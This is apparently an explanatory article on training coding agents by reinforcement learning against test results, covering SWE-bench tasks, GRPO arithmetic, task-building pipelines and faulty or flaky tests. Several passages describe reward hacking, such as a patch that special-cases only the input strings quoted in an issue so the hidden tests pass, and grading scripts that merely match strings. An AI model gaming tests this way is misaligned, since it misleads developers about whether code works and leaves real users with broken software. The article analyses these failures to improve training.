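# Training software engineering agents with test results and guidance

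## What the agent does and what it can be rewarded for

A software engineering agent is a language model together with a program that lets it read files, run commands and edit code over many turns. Most papers call this program the scaffold, and some call it the harness. The agent's usual job is to resolve an issue, which is a bug report or feature request filed against a code repository. Developers now train such agents by reinforcement learning (RL). The agent tries a task many times, each try receives a number called the reward, and training makes the behaviour that led to higher rewards more likely. RL suits software because projects come with automated tests, so a training system can run the tests on the changed code and turn the result into a reward without anyone reading the code.

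Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual task format in *SWE-bench*, a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (developers' proposals to merge changes) and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue, changed the project's test files and made at least one failing test pass. Each task consists of the issue text, a snapshot of the repository from before the fix, and tests. The human fix serves as the reference patch (a patch is a set of code changes).

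The tests fall into two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the snapshot and pass once the reference patch is applied. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after, so they catch a fix that breaks something else. A patch resolves the issue only if every test in both groups passes. The agent gets the issue and the code but not these tests, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains. That page also announced SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software developers had screened for fairness. *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as a triple (D, C, T) of description, codebase and tests. The agent uses D and C to produce a patch P. Running T on the patched codebase gives an outcome r, which is 1 or 0.

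### One issue and one attempt

An invented issue will serve as the running example. It concerns a small Python library for dates, and its text reads:

> `parse_date("2024-03-10T09:00:00+02:00")` returns 09:00 with no time zone. The same happens with `"2024-03-10T09:00:00Z"`.

The ending `+02:00` means two hours ahead of universal time, and `Z` means universal time. The parser drops both. The developer who fixed the bug added two fail-to-pass tests, one for each string in the issue. Another 40 tests, on cases such as leap years and malformed input, are pass-to-pass. These counts are ordinary for SWE-bench, where 40% of tasks have at least two fail-to-pass tests and the median task has 51 further tests to check that older functions still work. The library is much smaller than the average SWE-bench codebase, which has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines outside its tests.

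Before an attempt begins, the training system starts a container, an isolated copy of an operating system with the snapshot and everything it depends on already installed. One attempt, meaning one complete run from issue to final patch, might then go like this:

1. The agent searches the repository for `parse_date` and finds it in `parser.py`.
2. It opens the file. One line picks the offset out of the string, and nothing further down uses it.
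3. It writes a short script that parses the first string from the issue. The output has no time zone, so the bug is real.
4. It edits `parser.py` so that the offset becomes a time zone on the returned date.
5. It tries both strings. The first now works. The second crashes, because the new code expects hours and minutes and gets `Z`.
6. It adds the missing case.
7. It runs the 40 older tests, which are already in the repository. All pass.
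8. It submits.

The system now takes the agent's changes as the patch, adds the two held-back tests and runs all 42. In the recipe that *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes, the tests enter the container only after the agent has finished. All 42 pass, so the reward is 1. If the agent had submitted after turn 4, 41 tests would have passed and the reward would have been 0.

Real attempts follow the same cycle of command and output. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, built one of the first scaffolds for it. At each turn the model writes a thought and a command, and the scaffold returns the result. SWE-agent shows at most 100 lines of a file at a time and rejects edits that fail a syntax check. Such details matter a good deal, since GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% of 300 tasks with SWE-agent and 11.0% with a plain Linux shell. Real attempts also run longer than eight turns. The 491 successful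 ones that Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* averaged about 19 turns, and *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) sets the limit at 100.

### Policy, reward and update

In RL terms the language model is a policy, a rule that gives each possible next action a probability. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) describes the policy's input as the history, which is the issue text followed by every command so far and its output. The history includes only as much of the machine's state as the commands have printed. An action is a piece of text, so its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that the model produces one at a time. After turn 5 above,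 the policy might give "handle `Z`" a probability of 0.6 and "submit now" 0.1, and training changes these probabilities.

The reward in this set-up is zero at every turn but the last, where it is 1 if the patch passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't. Because the policy is probabilistic, repeated attempts at one task differ, and the system can compare them. Golubev and colleagues' training run made ten attempts per task. The most common method here, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), then updates the model's weights to make the actions in attempts with above-average reward more probable and those in below-average attempts less probable. Because it compares whole attempts, it reinforces the careless edit at turn 4 of the successful attempt above as strongly as the repair at turn 6.

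That stays true when the scaffold splits an attempt into pieces. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 36% of attempts in its coding runs remained one continuous piece of training text, because scaffolds summarise old context, start sub-agents or pass text back in a form that splits into different tokens. The average attempt became 2.4 training samples, and each sample received the whole attempt's reward.

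Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a mechanical check as its reward. In the older practice of learning from human preferences, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains against those predictions. (Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the second model and trains on the pairs themselves.) For the date parser, learning from preferences would mean asking reviewers which of two patches they would rather merge, whereas the RLVR reward comes from running 42 tests.

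A second difference, which people often confuse with the first, is the number of steps. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes preference training as a single-step problem, with one prompt and one answer, whereas an agent acts many times in an environment that changes as it acts. The two differences are independent, since a maths problem with a checkable answer gives a verifiable reward for a single step.

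Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, sort the possible rewards by source. Tests and compilers give results that do not depend on any model, while learned scores can drift as the models that produce them change. The survey describes the first kind as deterministic, but real test suites are not always so. Golubev and colleagues ran each task's tests 50 times and discarded the tasks whose results varied. Comparison with a reference falls between the two kinds. *SWE-RL* (2025) rewarded a model for producing text similar to the reference patch, which takes little compute because no code has to run. On the date parser, though, a correct fix in a different function could score poorly. Masud and colleagues recommend tests as the main reward for issue resolution wherever a repository has them, with other rewards as supplements.

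In October 2023 the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tried resolved 1.96% of SWE-bench, and the training data they released had no environment in which to run tests. In December 2024 Pan and colleagues released SWE-Gym, with 2,438 runnable training tasks, though they fine-tuned on successful attempts and did not run full RL. The first large RL runs came in 2025, starting with SWE-RL in February. In July Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) introduced DeepSWE-Preview, an open model that went from 23% to 42% on SWE-bench Verified with test results as its only reward. In August Golubev and colleagues took a larger model from 11% to 39%, with the first nine points coming from fine-tuning on successful attempts. By 2026 RL on runnable repository tasks had become a routine stage of model training. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes it, as does the *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical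 Report* (2026) for a vision-language model. In Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it is one part of an RL stage with over 100 million attempts.

### Two weaknesses of a pass-or-fail reward

The first weakness is that the reward is sparse. Suppose a weaker model makes eight attempts at the date parser. Five never find the right line, and three fix `+02:00` but crash on `Z`. All eight score 0, so the three partial fixes count the same as the five complete failures. No attempt scores above the average, so the update has nothing to reinforce. If the model has a 1% chance of solving a task, a group of eight attempts includes a success about 8% of the time, and the computation used for the other 92% of groups is wasted.

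Tasks this hard are common. Before training, the model that Golubev and colleagues started from scored zero on all ten attempts for 69% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Together AI tried two other collections of training tasks for DeepSWE-Preview and saw little improvement, often with a high share of tasks that no attempt in the group solved.

The second weakness is that an agent can earn the reward without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose the agent's patch to the date parser handles only two endings, attaching an offset of two hours if the string ends in `+02:00` and zero if it ends in `Z`. All 42 tests pass and the reward is 1, but a date from New York, ending in `-05:00`, still loses its time zone. The agent could write this patch without seeing the tests because the issue quotes the same two strings that the tests use. If the model produces this patch more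 often than the general one, it will learn the shortcut during training.

The invented case is realistic. One task that OpenAI presents as a good example comes from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. Its fail-to-pass test checks only the expression quoted in the issue. The annotator gave the test the best possible grade, which seems fair for measuring a model that is trying to fix the bug. The test is a weaker reward in a long training run, because a patch that special-cased this expression would also pass. Developers take precautions against this. *One to More, More to One* (2026), for example, audits its tasks and adds controls during each run to keep the agent from gaming the tests.

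An agent can also get an undeserved pass by accident. Together AI describes agents that happen to write a correct patch without realizing it, then edit unrelated files until they run out of turns. Rewarding such an attempt also reinforces the aimless editing.

### Where guidance can enter

Guidance here means any information beyond pass or fail that steers training. It can enter at three places, and the place determines what the agent can gain by gaming it.

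Guidance can enter the attempt as a hint. After the eight failures above, the system might add a sentence to the task, such as "the offset can also be the letter Z", and let the agent try again. The hint changes what the agent does, but the same 42 tests still decide the reward.

The system might also change the starting point by saving the container as it stood after turn 5, with `+02:00` working and `Z` crashing, and starting new attempts from there, still scored only by the tests. Each attempt then needs only one good edit to pass, so a group of eight is much more likely to contain both passes and failures.

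Both methods address sparse rewards, but neither makes it harder for an incorrect patch to pass the tests. The two-ending patch receives a reward of 1 with or without a hint, and a hint that revealed what the tests check would make that patch easier to find. Help also makes the task easier, so a reward received with help does not show whether the agent can later succeed without it.

The third place is the reward itself, which can include a process score. This is a number, usually from a model or a rubric, that rates how the agent carried out the attempt or how good the patch looks. Suppose the reward is the test result plus 0.3 times a score between 0 and 1. A failed attempt that fixed `+02:00` and scored 0.8 gets 0.24, and a failed attempt that never opened `parser.py` and scored 0.1 gets 0.03. Failed attempts that would all have received zero are now ranked, which gives the update a direction.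 The score can also separate two passing patches. If the scorer detects the special-casing and gives the two-ending patch 0.1, that patch gets a reward of 1.03, against 1.18 for a general fix with a score of 0.6. But if the scorer gives the two-ending patch 0.9 because of a tidy explanation, its reward is 1.27, and training favours the shortcut more strongly than the tests alone would have.

The reward then depends on the scorer as well as the tests, so the agent can also game the scorer. Posterior-GRPO, as Masud and colleagues describe it, limits this by counting the score only for attempts that pass the tests, so a high score cannot make up for failing them. But when every attempt in a group fails, the rewards are all zero again, and the score no longer helps with sparse rewards. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) instead tries to make the process reward itself verifiable, using Lean 4, a language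 for machine-checked proofs.

The line between test-only rewards and shared ones is not always sharp. Golubev and colleagues subtract a penalty from the test result when an attempt runs past a set number of turns, so a slow pass can earn less than a quick one. Their method is still much closer to test-only rewards, because the penalty is based on a count of turns and not on a judgment of the work.

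## Building tasks whose tests can serve as a reward

A training run needs thousands of tasks like the date parser, each with a container that starts reliably and tests that distinguish working fixes from failed ones. Most of these tasks come from merged pull requests, and language models now do much of the work of building them.

### From a pull request to a task

Suppose the pull request that fixed the date parser changed `parser.py` and added its two tests to `test_parser.py`. Turning it into a task takes five steps:

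1. Split the change into a fix patch (the edit to `parser.py`) and a test patch (the two new tests). The fix patch becomes the reference patch.
2. Restore the repository to the commit just before the pull request.
3. Build a container with that snapshot and everything it needs to run.
4. Apply the test patch and run the tests. The two new ones should fail and the 40 older ones should pass.
5. Apply the fix patch as well and run the tests again. All 42 should pass.

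The two runs also identify the fail-to-pass tests, and a pull request that yields none is no use as a task.

Configuring the container is the hard part. Pan and colleagues spent about 200 hours doing this by hand for 11 repositories in SWE-Gym. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an agent that inspects the repository, tries to install it and revises its script after each error. On 103 tasks with known working set-ups, a fixed sequence of prompts reproduced the right fail-to-pass tests 12% of the time. The best agent did so 27% of the time, and when given ten tries per task, it succeeded at least once on 63% of tasks.

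The real run allowed one try per repository and reused the result for every pull request from it. The model calls for 21,692 repositories cost only about $1,900, but the yield was low. Of the 583,809 pull requests that entered this stage, 41,349 got a working container and at least one fail-to-pass test. Filters for unclear issues and unstable tests then left 32,079. Small mistakes in a container can also make the tests meaningless. For example, a patch to a C++ program has no effect until the program is recompiled, so the agent has to add a rebuild before the second test run.

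A task can fail at step 4 and pass at step 5 but still have a worthless reward. In *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote one script per task, which had to report failure on the broken code and success on the fixed code. For the date parser, a script that searches `parser.py` for the word `timezone` could meet that condition without parsing a single date. If that script determined the reward, an agent could get the reward by typing the word in a comment.

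Models sometimes write scripts that only match strings instead of running the code. On 320 test pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a script that told the two states apart in 85.0% of cases, but the script did so by running the code in only 77.8% of cases. Chen and colleagues therefore have a model read each script while the agent is still working, and the agent must start again if the script only matches strings.

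The finished task still has to work on the machines used for training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes checking each task again under the training system's resource and isolation limits. *LEGO-RL* (2026) lists faults found at this stage: tests that need a network connection, builds that stop halfway and, in 2.5% of cases, a grader that applies the reference patch itself. It reports a failed build as a set-up failure instead of giving a zero reward, because a zero would count against whatever the agent did in that attempt. Builders also have to remove copies of the real fix from the container to keep agents from gaming the tests.

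### Where the training tasks come from

Few pull requests have both an issue and tests. Badertdinov and colleagues started from 29.5 million pull requests, and only 805,598 had both. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) instead uses single commits, which are far more numerous. A language model writes the issue text from the code change and the failing tests, and also writes the tests when a commit has none.

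*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) reversed the order of work by first building a container for each repository in its current, working state, then breaking the code in many different ways. It kept every change that made a previously passing test fail.

| Collection | Built by | Tasks | Repositories | Languages | Origin of bug and issue text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | Pan and colleagues | 2,438 | 11 | Python | Real bugs, human issues |
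| R2E-Gym | Jain and colleagues | 8,135 (4,578 used for training) | 10 in the training subset | Python | Real commits, model-written issues, some model-written tests |
| SWE-smith | Yang and colleagues | 50,137 | 128 | Python | Mostly synthetic bugs, model-written issues |
| SWE-rebench V2 | Badertdinov and colleagues | 32,079 | 3,617 | 20 languages | Real bugs, human issues |
| SWE-Universe | Chen and colleagues | 807,693 | 52,960 | Python 25%, the rest mainly JavaScript/TypeScript, Go, Java and Rust | Real changes, human issues for 89% and pull request text for the rest |

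Some of these sets are less varied than their task counts suggest. SWE-smith averages 381 tasks per repository and has 2,277 from pandas, a data analysis library. Nearly a third of SWE-Gym's tasks also come from pandas. SWE-Universe, by contrast, averages 15 tasks per repository.

SWE-Universe is so large partly because its pipeline turned 76% of about a million candidate pull requests into tasks, while SWE-rebench V2 converted roughly 7% at the comparable stage. Part of the gap exists because the SWE-Universe agent works on each pull request separately and can keep revising for up to 100 turns. SWE-Universe probably also applies a looser standard, since the agent may write its own test when it cannot easily run the developers' tests, and the outcome is a single pass or fail rather than a result for each test.

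Chen and colleagues found ambiguous descriptions, faulty containers and mismatched tests in the resulting tasks. Using a model as a grader, they judged the tasks equal in quality to those in *SWE-rebench*, V2's predecessor, which has over 21,000 Python tasks. However, the grader agreed with human labels only 79% of the time. The tasks are at least good enough to learn from. RL on them raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Multilingual, a benchmark of 300 tasks in nine languages other than Python, from about 32% to a peak of 42%.

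### What real and synthetic bugs buy

Synthetic bugs make it easier to create many tasks. SWE-smith cost $1,360 to build and took one person about 20 hours. Its containers take up 295 GB because tasks from one repository share a container, whereas SWE-Gym needs 6 TB for a twentieth as many tasks.

How the bug is made matters, though. In the date parser, SWE-smith could delete the branch for `Z` by a mechanical rule, ask a model to insert a bug into `parse_date`, or show a model only the function's header and description and have it rewrite the function, perhaps incorrectly. It can also have a model undo an old pull request. For each kind of task, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 507 successful attempts and tested it on SWE-bench Verified. The model solved 9.2% after training on undone pull requests, 8.8% after rewritten functions, 8.6% after mechanical edits and 5.7% after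 bugs inserted on request. The margins of error are 1.5 to 1.8 points, so the first three results are indistinguishable and only the last is clearly worse.

Model-written issue text also worked nearly as well as human-written text. Jain and colleagues got 27.8% with it and 28.0% with human issues. But these comparisons all used fine-tuning on a stronger model's successes, where the tests only select which attempts to copy. In RL the tests grade every attempt the agent makes, and the origin of the issue text may matter more. Both the R2E-Gym and SWE-smith pipelines show the writing model a failing test, and SWE-smith asks it to include code that reproduces the failure. An issue written this way is unlikely to omit something needed to pass the tests. It also reveals which inputs the tests will use, which makes it easier for the agent to special-case them.

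By contrast, the person who wrote the issue about the date parser had not seen the fix or its tests. People usually write issues this way in real work, which is why some human-written issues leave out things that the tests require.

Developers also use synthetic bugs to get harder tasks, because an agent learns as little from a task it always solves as from one it never solves. *BugPilot* (2025) has an agent add a new feature and keeps any bugs it introduces by accident. These bugs were harder than those of SWE-smith and R2E-Gym for all three models tested. *SWE-at-Scale* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 13,407 reversed real fixes to turn correct code into buggy code. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 33% of the tasks from the stronger version of this method, compared with 92% of SWE-bench Verified. When three engineers compared the synthetic bugs with real ones, the majority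 judged the synthetic bug more likely to occur in practice 61% of the time. This is good evidence that the bugs are realistic. The low solve rate is weaker evidence that the tasks are good, because missing information also makes a task hard.

### When the tests give the wrong answer

A false positive is a wrong patch that passes the tests. Suppose the agent's new code for the date parser reads the hours and minutes of the offset but ignores the sign, so that `-05:00` is read as five hours ahead of universal time. Neither new test uses a negative offset, and all 42 tests pass. The agent made this mistake without trying to game the tests.

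A false negative is a correct patch that fails the tests. Suppose the developer had put the fix in a new function, `parse_offset`, that the issue never mentions, and one of the new tests called it directly. An agent that repaired `parse_date` correctly would fail that test because `parse_offset` did not exist. Badertdinov and colleagues found hidden naming requirements like this in their own tasks.

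Eight attempts at the date parser can illustrate how each error affects the update. Two patches are correct, one ignores the sign, and five fail outright. In its simplest form, an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward.

- With correct grading the mean is 0.25. The right patches get +0.75 each and the other six attempts get −0.25.
- If the tests pass the patch that ignores the sign, the mean is 0.375 and all three passing patches get +0.625. Training reinforces the wrong patch as strongly as the right ones.
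- If the tests instead reject one of the two right patches, the mean is 0.125 and that patch gets −0.125, so training makes a correct solution less likely.

If the tests reject every correct patch, all eight rewards are zero and the agent learns nothing false. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) points out that labelling errors affect the policy only in tasks whose attempts receive different rewards. Developers often keep only those tasks because they are the informative ones, so their filtering leaves the harmful errors in place.

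The same study found 484 false positives among attempts at SWE-Gym tasks, each confirmed by running an input that exposes the wrong patch. New tests caught only a quarter of these, and a policy trained with the new tests passed them just 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points more often than one trained without them. The study also warns against judging a training set by the reward that agents earn on it, since a flawed test can raise or lower that reward without any change in skill. Its runs lasted only 80 steps and used one base model.

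*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models such errors using the probability α that the tests pass a wrong patch and the probability β that they fail a right one. The average reward is then 1 − β for a right patch and α for a wrong one, and training relies on the difference, 1 − α − β. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the difference is 0.7, so learning is slower but still favours right patches. If α + β equals 1, the reward does not distinguish right patches from wrong ones, and if the sum is above 1, the reward favours wrong patches.

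This arithmetic holds only if errors are random, and many aren't. The patch that ignores the sign always passes, so an agent that finds it gets the same undeserved reward each time it attempts the task.

### Flaky tests

Flaky tests are closer to random noise. *REAP* (2026) defines them as tests whose outcome varies without any change to the code. The date library might have a test that compares a parsed date with today's date and fails if the clock passes midnight between two lines.

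A patch must pass every test, so small failure rates add up. If each of the 42 tests failed independently 1% of the time, a correct patch would earn the reward only 66% of the time. SWE-Gym tasks have 761 tests on average, and with that many, a failure rate of one in a thousand per test would reduce this to 47%. Most flakiness therefore produces false negatives. But if a flaky test happened to fail at step 4 and pass at step 5, the pipeline would record it as fail-to-pass. If the task had no other fail-to-pass test, a patch that did nothing could then earn the reward by luck.

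The standard remedy for unstable tests is to run them repeatedly. Badertdinov and colleagues ran each task three times and dropped 970 of 33,049 for unstable results. Three runs reliably catch only the most unstable tests, since a test that fails one time in ten passes all three 73% of the time. It would pass all 50 of the runs that Golubev and colleagues used only 0.5% of the time. *REAP* adds warm-up runs so that a temporary infrastructure fault does not affect the run that counts.

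How much the remaining noise matters depends partly on whether it affects attempts separately or together. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) studies this by flipping test results at random. In some settings each attempt has its own chance of error, and in others a single draw applies to the whole group. Separate errors tend to cancel over many attempts, while a shared error distorts the whole comparison. Because the experiments draw fresh noise each time training returns to a task, they model flaky tests fairly well but not a lasting gap, such as a test suite that never checks negative offsets.

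### Judging tasks before training on them

Finding out whether an issue is too vague or its tests check something else requires reading the task, because repeated runs cannot reveal either problem. SWE-rebench V2 uses three language models for this and keeps a task only if all three rate the issue as clear enough to implement. Badertdinov and colleagues tested prompts for this filter on 1,699 tasks that people had labelled. With the prompt they adopted, 83% of the issues that a single model flagged as underspecified had the same human label, but the model caught only 10% of the underspecified issues. The human labels were strict, since the harshest of three annotators decided each one, but a filter of this kind still lets most unclear tasks through.

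In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team at Alibaba used an agent as the judge. It works inside the task's container, where it can read files, run commands and inspect the tests, and it answers two questions:

- Is the instruction clear enough for an engineer to make a meaningful attempt?
- Do the tests match the instruction, or are they stricter or more lenient?

Stricter tests lead to false negatives, like the one that calls `parse_offset`. More lenient tests lead to false positives, like the suite with no negative offsets. The team compared the judge's answers with human labels, taking a majority of three votes each time:

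| What the judge had | Clear instruction: precision / recall | Matching tests: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 95.5% / 92.2% | 73.5% / 76.6% |
| Task and worked examples | 100% / 85.7% | 78.7% / 78.7% |
| Task, worked examples and reference patch | 100% / 83.1% | 75.9% / 87.2% |

Precision is the share of the judge's positive answers that the human labels confirm, and recall is the share of human positives that the judge finds. If a positive means a good task, as the label names suggest, then roughly one in four tasks that the judge approves on the second question has tests that don't match. Judging the tests is harder because it requires working out from the source code what they cover.

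Some of the team's examples of bad tasks are extreme. One instruction says only "do-while loop", but its tests also require support for an unrelated operator. Another refers the reader to a private Slack channel. A third describes an import that fails when an optional package is missing, but its tests check unrelated plasma physics calculations. In a fourth, the test expects a misspelled output message.

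The team ran an internal Qwen3-Turbo model several times on each *SWE-rebench* task and grouped the tasks by solve rate. The judge's most useful finding was that the group with no successes contained a much larger fraction of badly made tasks than the other groups. The groups with high solve rates consisted mostly of good tasks.

SWE-rebench V2 offers some support from a different set of labels. Badertdinov and colleagues compared tasks flagged for problems such as hidden names or dependence on outside web pages with unflagged tasks of similar language and patch size. Within three tries, GLM-4.7 solved 34% of the unflagged tasks and 6% of the flagged ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 28% and 8%. The sample had only 60 tasks, and the labels came from an analysis of these same models' failures, so some gap was expected. Even so, a gap this wide is hard to attribute to difficulty alone.

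The Qwen team then ran RL on an internal Qwen-Turbo model with and without the filter. The filtered run did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, and about the same on SWE-bench Verified. This supports filtering but does not isolate the effect of cleaner rewards, because removing bad tasks also removes many that no attempt solves, which alone gives each training step more signal to learn from. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* calls for comparisons at matched size and difficulty for this reason. In its own runs, a filtered version of the original data earned the highest training reward of all the datasets but showed no average gain on held-out tasks.

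### Checking an unsolved task before adding guidance

When an agent leaves a task unsolved, a developer should check whether it could have solved the task with what it was given before trying hints or restarts. The task may just be hard, as many in the screened SWE-bench Verified were for Golubev and colleagues' starting model, but the Qwen result makes a bad task likely enough to justify checking first.

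Part of checking a task is mechanical. In the training container, the reference patch should pass the tests on repeated runs, and the unchanged code should fail them. Every name, message or value that the tests require should appear in the issue or the repository, or follow from them. SWE-rebench V2 helps with this by listing the functions and classes that each task's tests use, with their signatures. A stronger model or a person can then try the task with the same materials as the agent.

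Adding the function's name to the issue for every attempt fixes the `parse_offset` version of the date parser task. Giving the name only as a hint after a failure would also raise the reward from zero to one, so the guidance would seem to have worked. But the agent would have learned nothing about time zones, and it would fail again without the hint, because even a skilled agent can't work out a name that appears nowhere. If the tests check something unrelated to the issue, as in the plasma physics case, rewriting the issue won't help, and the task needs new tests or should be removed.

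## Training on test results alone

The simplest way to train on such tasks is to let the agent attempt them without help and reward it only for passing the tests. GRPO and its variants are the usual methods. Developers first used them widely on problems with a single answer, such as mathematics, and the calculations hardly change for an agent that acts over many turns. But sparse rewards become a bigger problem, because the agent solves fewer of the tasks and each result covers more actions.

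### One update, step by step

Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the date parser. One passes all 42 tests. Three fix `+02:00`, submit without trying the other string and fail on `Z`. Four never find the right line. A GRPO update then goes like this:

1. The current policy makes all eight attempts from the same starting point, each in its own container.
2. The system runs the tests on each patch. One reward is 1 and seven are 0.
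3. The system computes the advantages. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. GRPO in its full form divides each attempt's difference from the mean by the standard deviation, so the success gets 0.875 / 0.331 = +2.65 and each failure gets −0.125 / 0.331 = −0.38.
4. Every token that the agent wrote takes the advantage of its attempt, and the update makes it more or less probable accordingly.

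The last step skips all text in the history that the agent did not write, such as file contents, error messages and test logs. Training on this text would teach the model to imitate terminal output. Together AI describes this masking as the change that extends GRPO from single answers to agents.

The eight advantages add up to zero, which makes it easy to see what the update favours. If all eight attempts begin by searching for `parse_date`, the pushes on that search cancel out. The edit to the right line occurs in the success and the three near misses, for a total of 2.65 − 3 × 0.38, or about +1.5. The update therefore reinforces the edit even though three of the four attempts that contain it failed. Submitting without trying `Z` occurs only in the near misses and gets about −1.1. (These sums treat all attempts as equally long and the actions as equally likely beforehand.)

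An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model, the critic, to estimate an advantage for each action. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, so it needs no critic and much less tuning, but it assigns the same advantage to every action in an attempt.

GRPO also limits how far one batch of attempts can move the model. It divides a token's new probability by the probability it had when the agent made the attempt, and stops pushing the probability further once this ratio leaves a set range. With a range of 0.8 to 1.2, GRPO stops raising a token that started at 0.01 once it passes 0.012, and one that started at 0.6 once it passes 0.72. New behaviour mostly begins with unlikely tokens, so using the same ratio limit for every token makes new behaviour slower to learn.

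DAPO, an extension of GRPO from 2025, therefore raises the upper limit, which helps keep the policy from settling too early on a few habits. Golubev and colleagues used 1.3 in their first stage. DAPO makes three other changes:

- It discards attempts whose advantage is zero.
- It subtracts a penalty from attempts that run too long.
- It averages over all tokens in the batch. The original GRPO averages within each attempt first, so a token in an attempt of 30,000 tokens counts a tenth as much as one in an attempt of 3,000, and long, rambling failures get off lightly.

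The ratio is meaningful only if the attempts were sampled from the policy. Partway through their run, Golubev and colleagues upgraded the software that generates attempts, and the new version excluded unlikely tokens by default. Test scores improved, then fell after 5 to 10 rounds of training. They recovered when the team restored unrestricted sampling.

Some developers skip the division by the standard deviation. Together AI did so for DeepSWE-Preview, and also compared each attempt with the mean of the others in its group. In the example, the success would get 1 − 0 = +1 and each failure 0 − 1/7 = −0.14. The division gives very hard and very easy tasks more weight relative to those in the middle. A group with one success in eight has about two thirds of the total weight of a group with four when the division is used, and less than half when it is skipped. The extra weight on hard tasks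 may help an agent that rarely succeeds, but it also makes a false positive more harmful. If the one pass came from the patch that ignores the sign of the offset, that patch would get the full +2.65.

### When every attempt gets the same result

A group of eight passes teaches as little as a group of eight failures, since every advantage is zero in both. Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability p and the group has G attempts. All of them pass with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so the chance that the group teaches nothing is

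p^G + (1 − p)^G.

| Success rate per attempt | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 10 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 90% | 53% |
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 60% | 4% |
| 20% | 41% | 17% | 11% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 13% | 0.8% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

The formula is symmetric, so a task that the agent solves 95% of the time is as uninformative as one it solves 5% of the time. A group of 8 has an even chance of being informative when the success rate reaches about 8%, and a group of 64 when it reaches about 1%.

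*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the largest of these group sizes, 64, to train an open model from NVIDIA. Each training step included 64 attempts at each of 16 tasks, or 1,024 attempts of up to 200 turns each. A group of 64 takes eight times as much compute as a group of 8, and the extra attempts help less than the table suggests.

A developer who runs 512 attempts on tasks with a 5% success rate can divide them into 64 groups of 8, of which about 22 will be informative, or 8 groups of 64, nearly all of which will be. Either way, the agent succeeds about 26 times, and nearly every success has failures in its group for comparison, so both designs reinforce about the same number of successful attempts. At a 1% success rate, one success takes 100 attempts on average, however the developer groups them.

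Larger groups help mainly when suitable tasks are scarce, because the model is then more likely to learn something each time a task is used. They also give a steadier estimate of the mean. If a developer has plenty of tasks at the right difficulty, using more tasks with smaller groups should work about as well.

Running many attempts at once also creates engineering problems. Together AI started 512 containers at every step of its final run. Other experiments running at the same time brought the total into the thousands, and the software that manages the containers crashed, so the team spread the work over a cluster that could grow beyond 1,000 processor cores. Golubev and colleagues waited for every attempt in a round to finish before updating the model, so one slow attempt could hold up a round of 3,000.

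### One result for a hundred turns

Even when a group of attempts includes a success, test results give little information about which actions mattered. Working this out is called credit assignment. The RL-trained model in *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) averaged 111 turns and about 32,500 written tokens per attempt on SWE-bench Verified, and a single pass or fail result covers the whole attempt.

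GRPO solves this only by averaging over many attempts. A useful action turns up more often in successes than in failures, so its average advantage is positive, while the updates to an irrelevant action tend to cancel out. The averaging can be slow. Suppose the agent passes a task 10% of the time overall, but 15% of the time when it tries both strings before submitting. The reward minus the mean then averages +0.05 for attempts with that check, but for any single attempt it is either +0.9 or −0.1. It takes roughly 50 such attempts before the average is even one standard error above zero. Meanwhile, all the other actions in those attempts receive the same large updates, which mostly don't reflect whether those actions helped.

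Golubev and colleagues call these updates noisy and inefficient and suggest three ways to make them more precise. The first is to reward intermediate results, such as passing some of the tests, which resembles a process score. The second is to bring back a critic that estimates an advantage for each step. The third is to start several attempts from the same partial attempt, so that differences in reward must come from the later actions.

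A model can still learn useful habits from test results alone. In examples from Together AI, DeepSWE-Preview writes scripts for edge cases and looks for existing tests to run before it submits. It also learned to use about 2,000 tokens of reasoning on a hard step, such as locating the bug, and only 100 to 200 on a routine one. Together AI selected these examples, so they don't show how common the habits were.

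Song and colleagues measured behaviour more systematically and found that their agent ran commands and edited files more often after RL. Its attempts most commonly lasted 120 to 140 turns, close to the limit of 150. More checking probably explains part of its higher score, but these figures could also mean that the agent had trouble deciding when it had finished, which was a problem earlier in that run.

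### Four training runs

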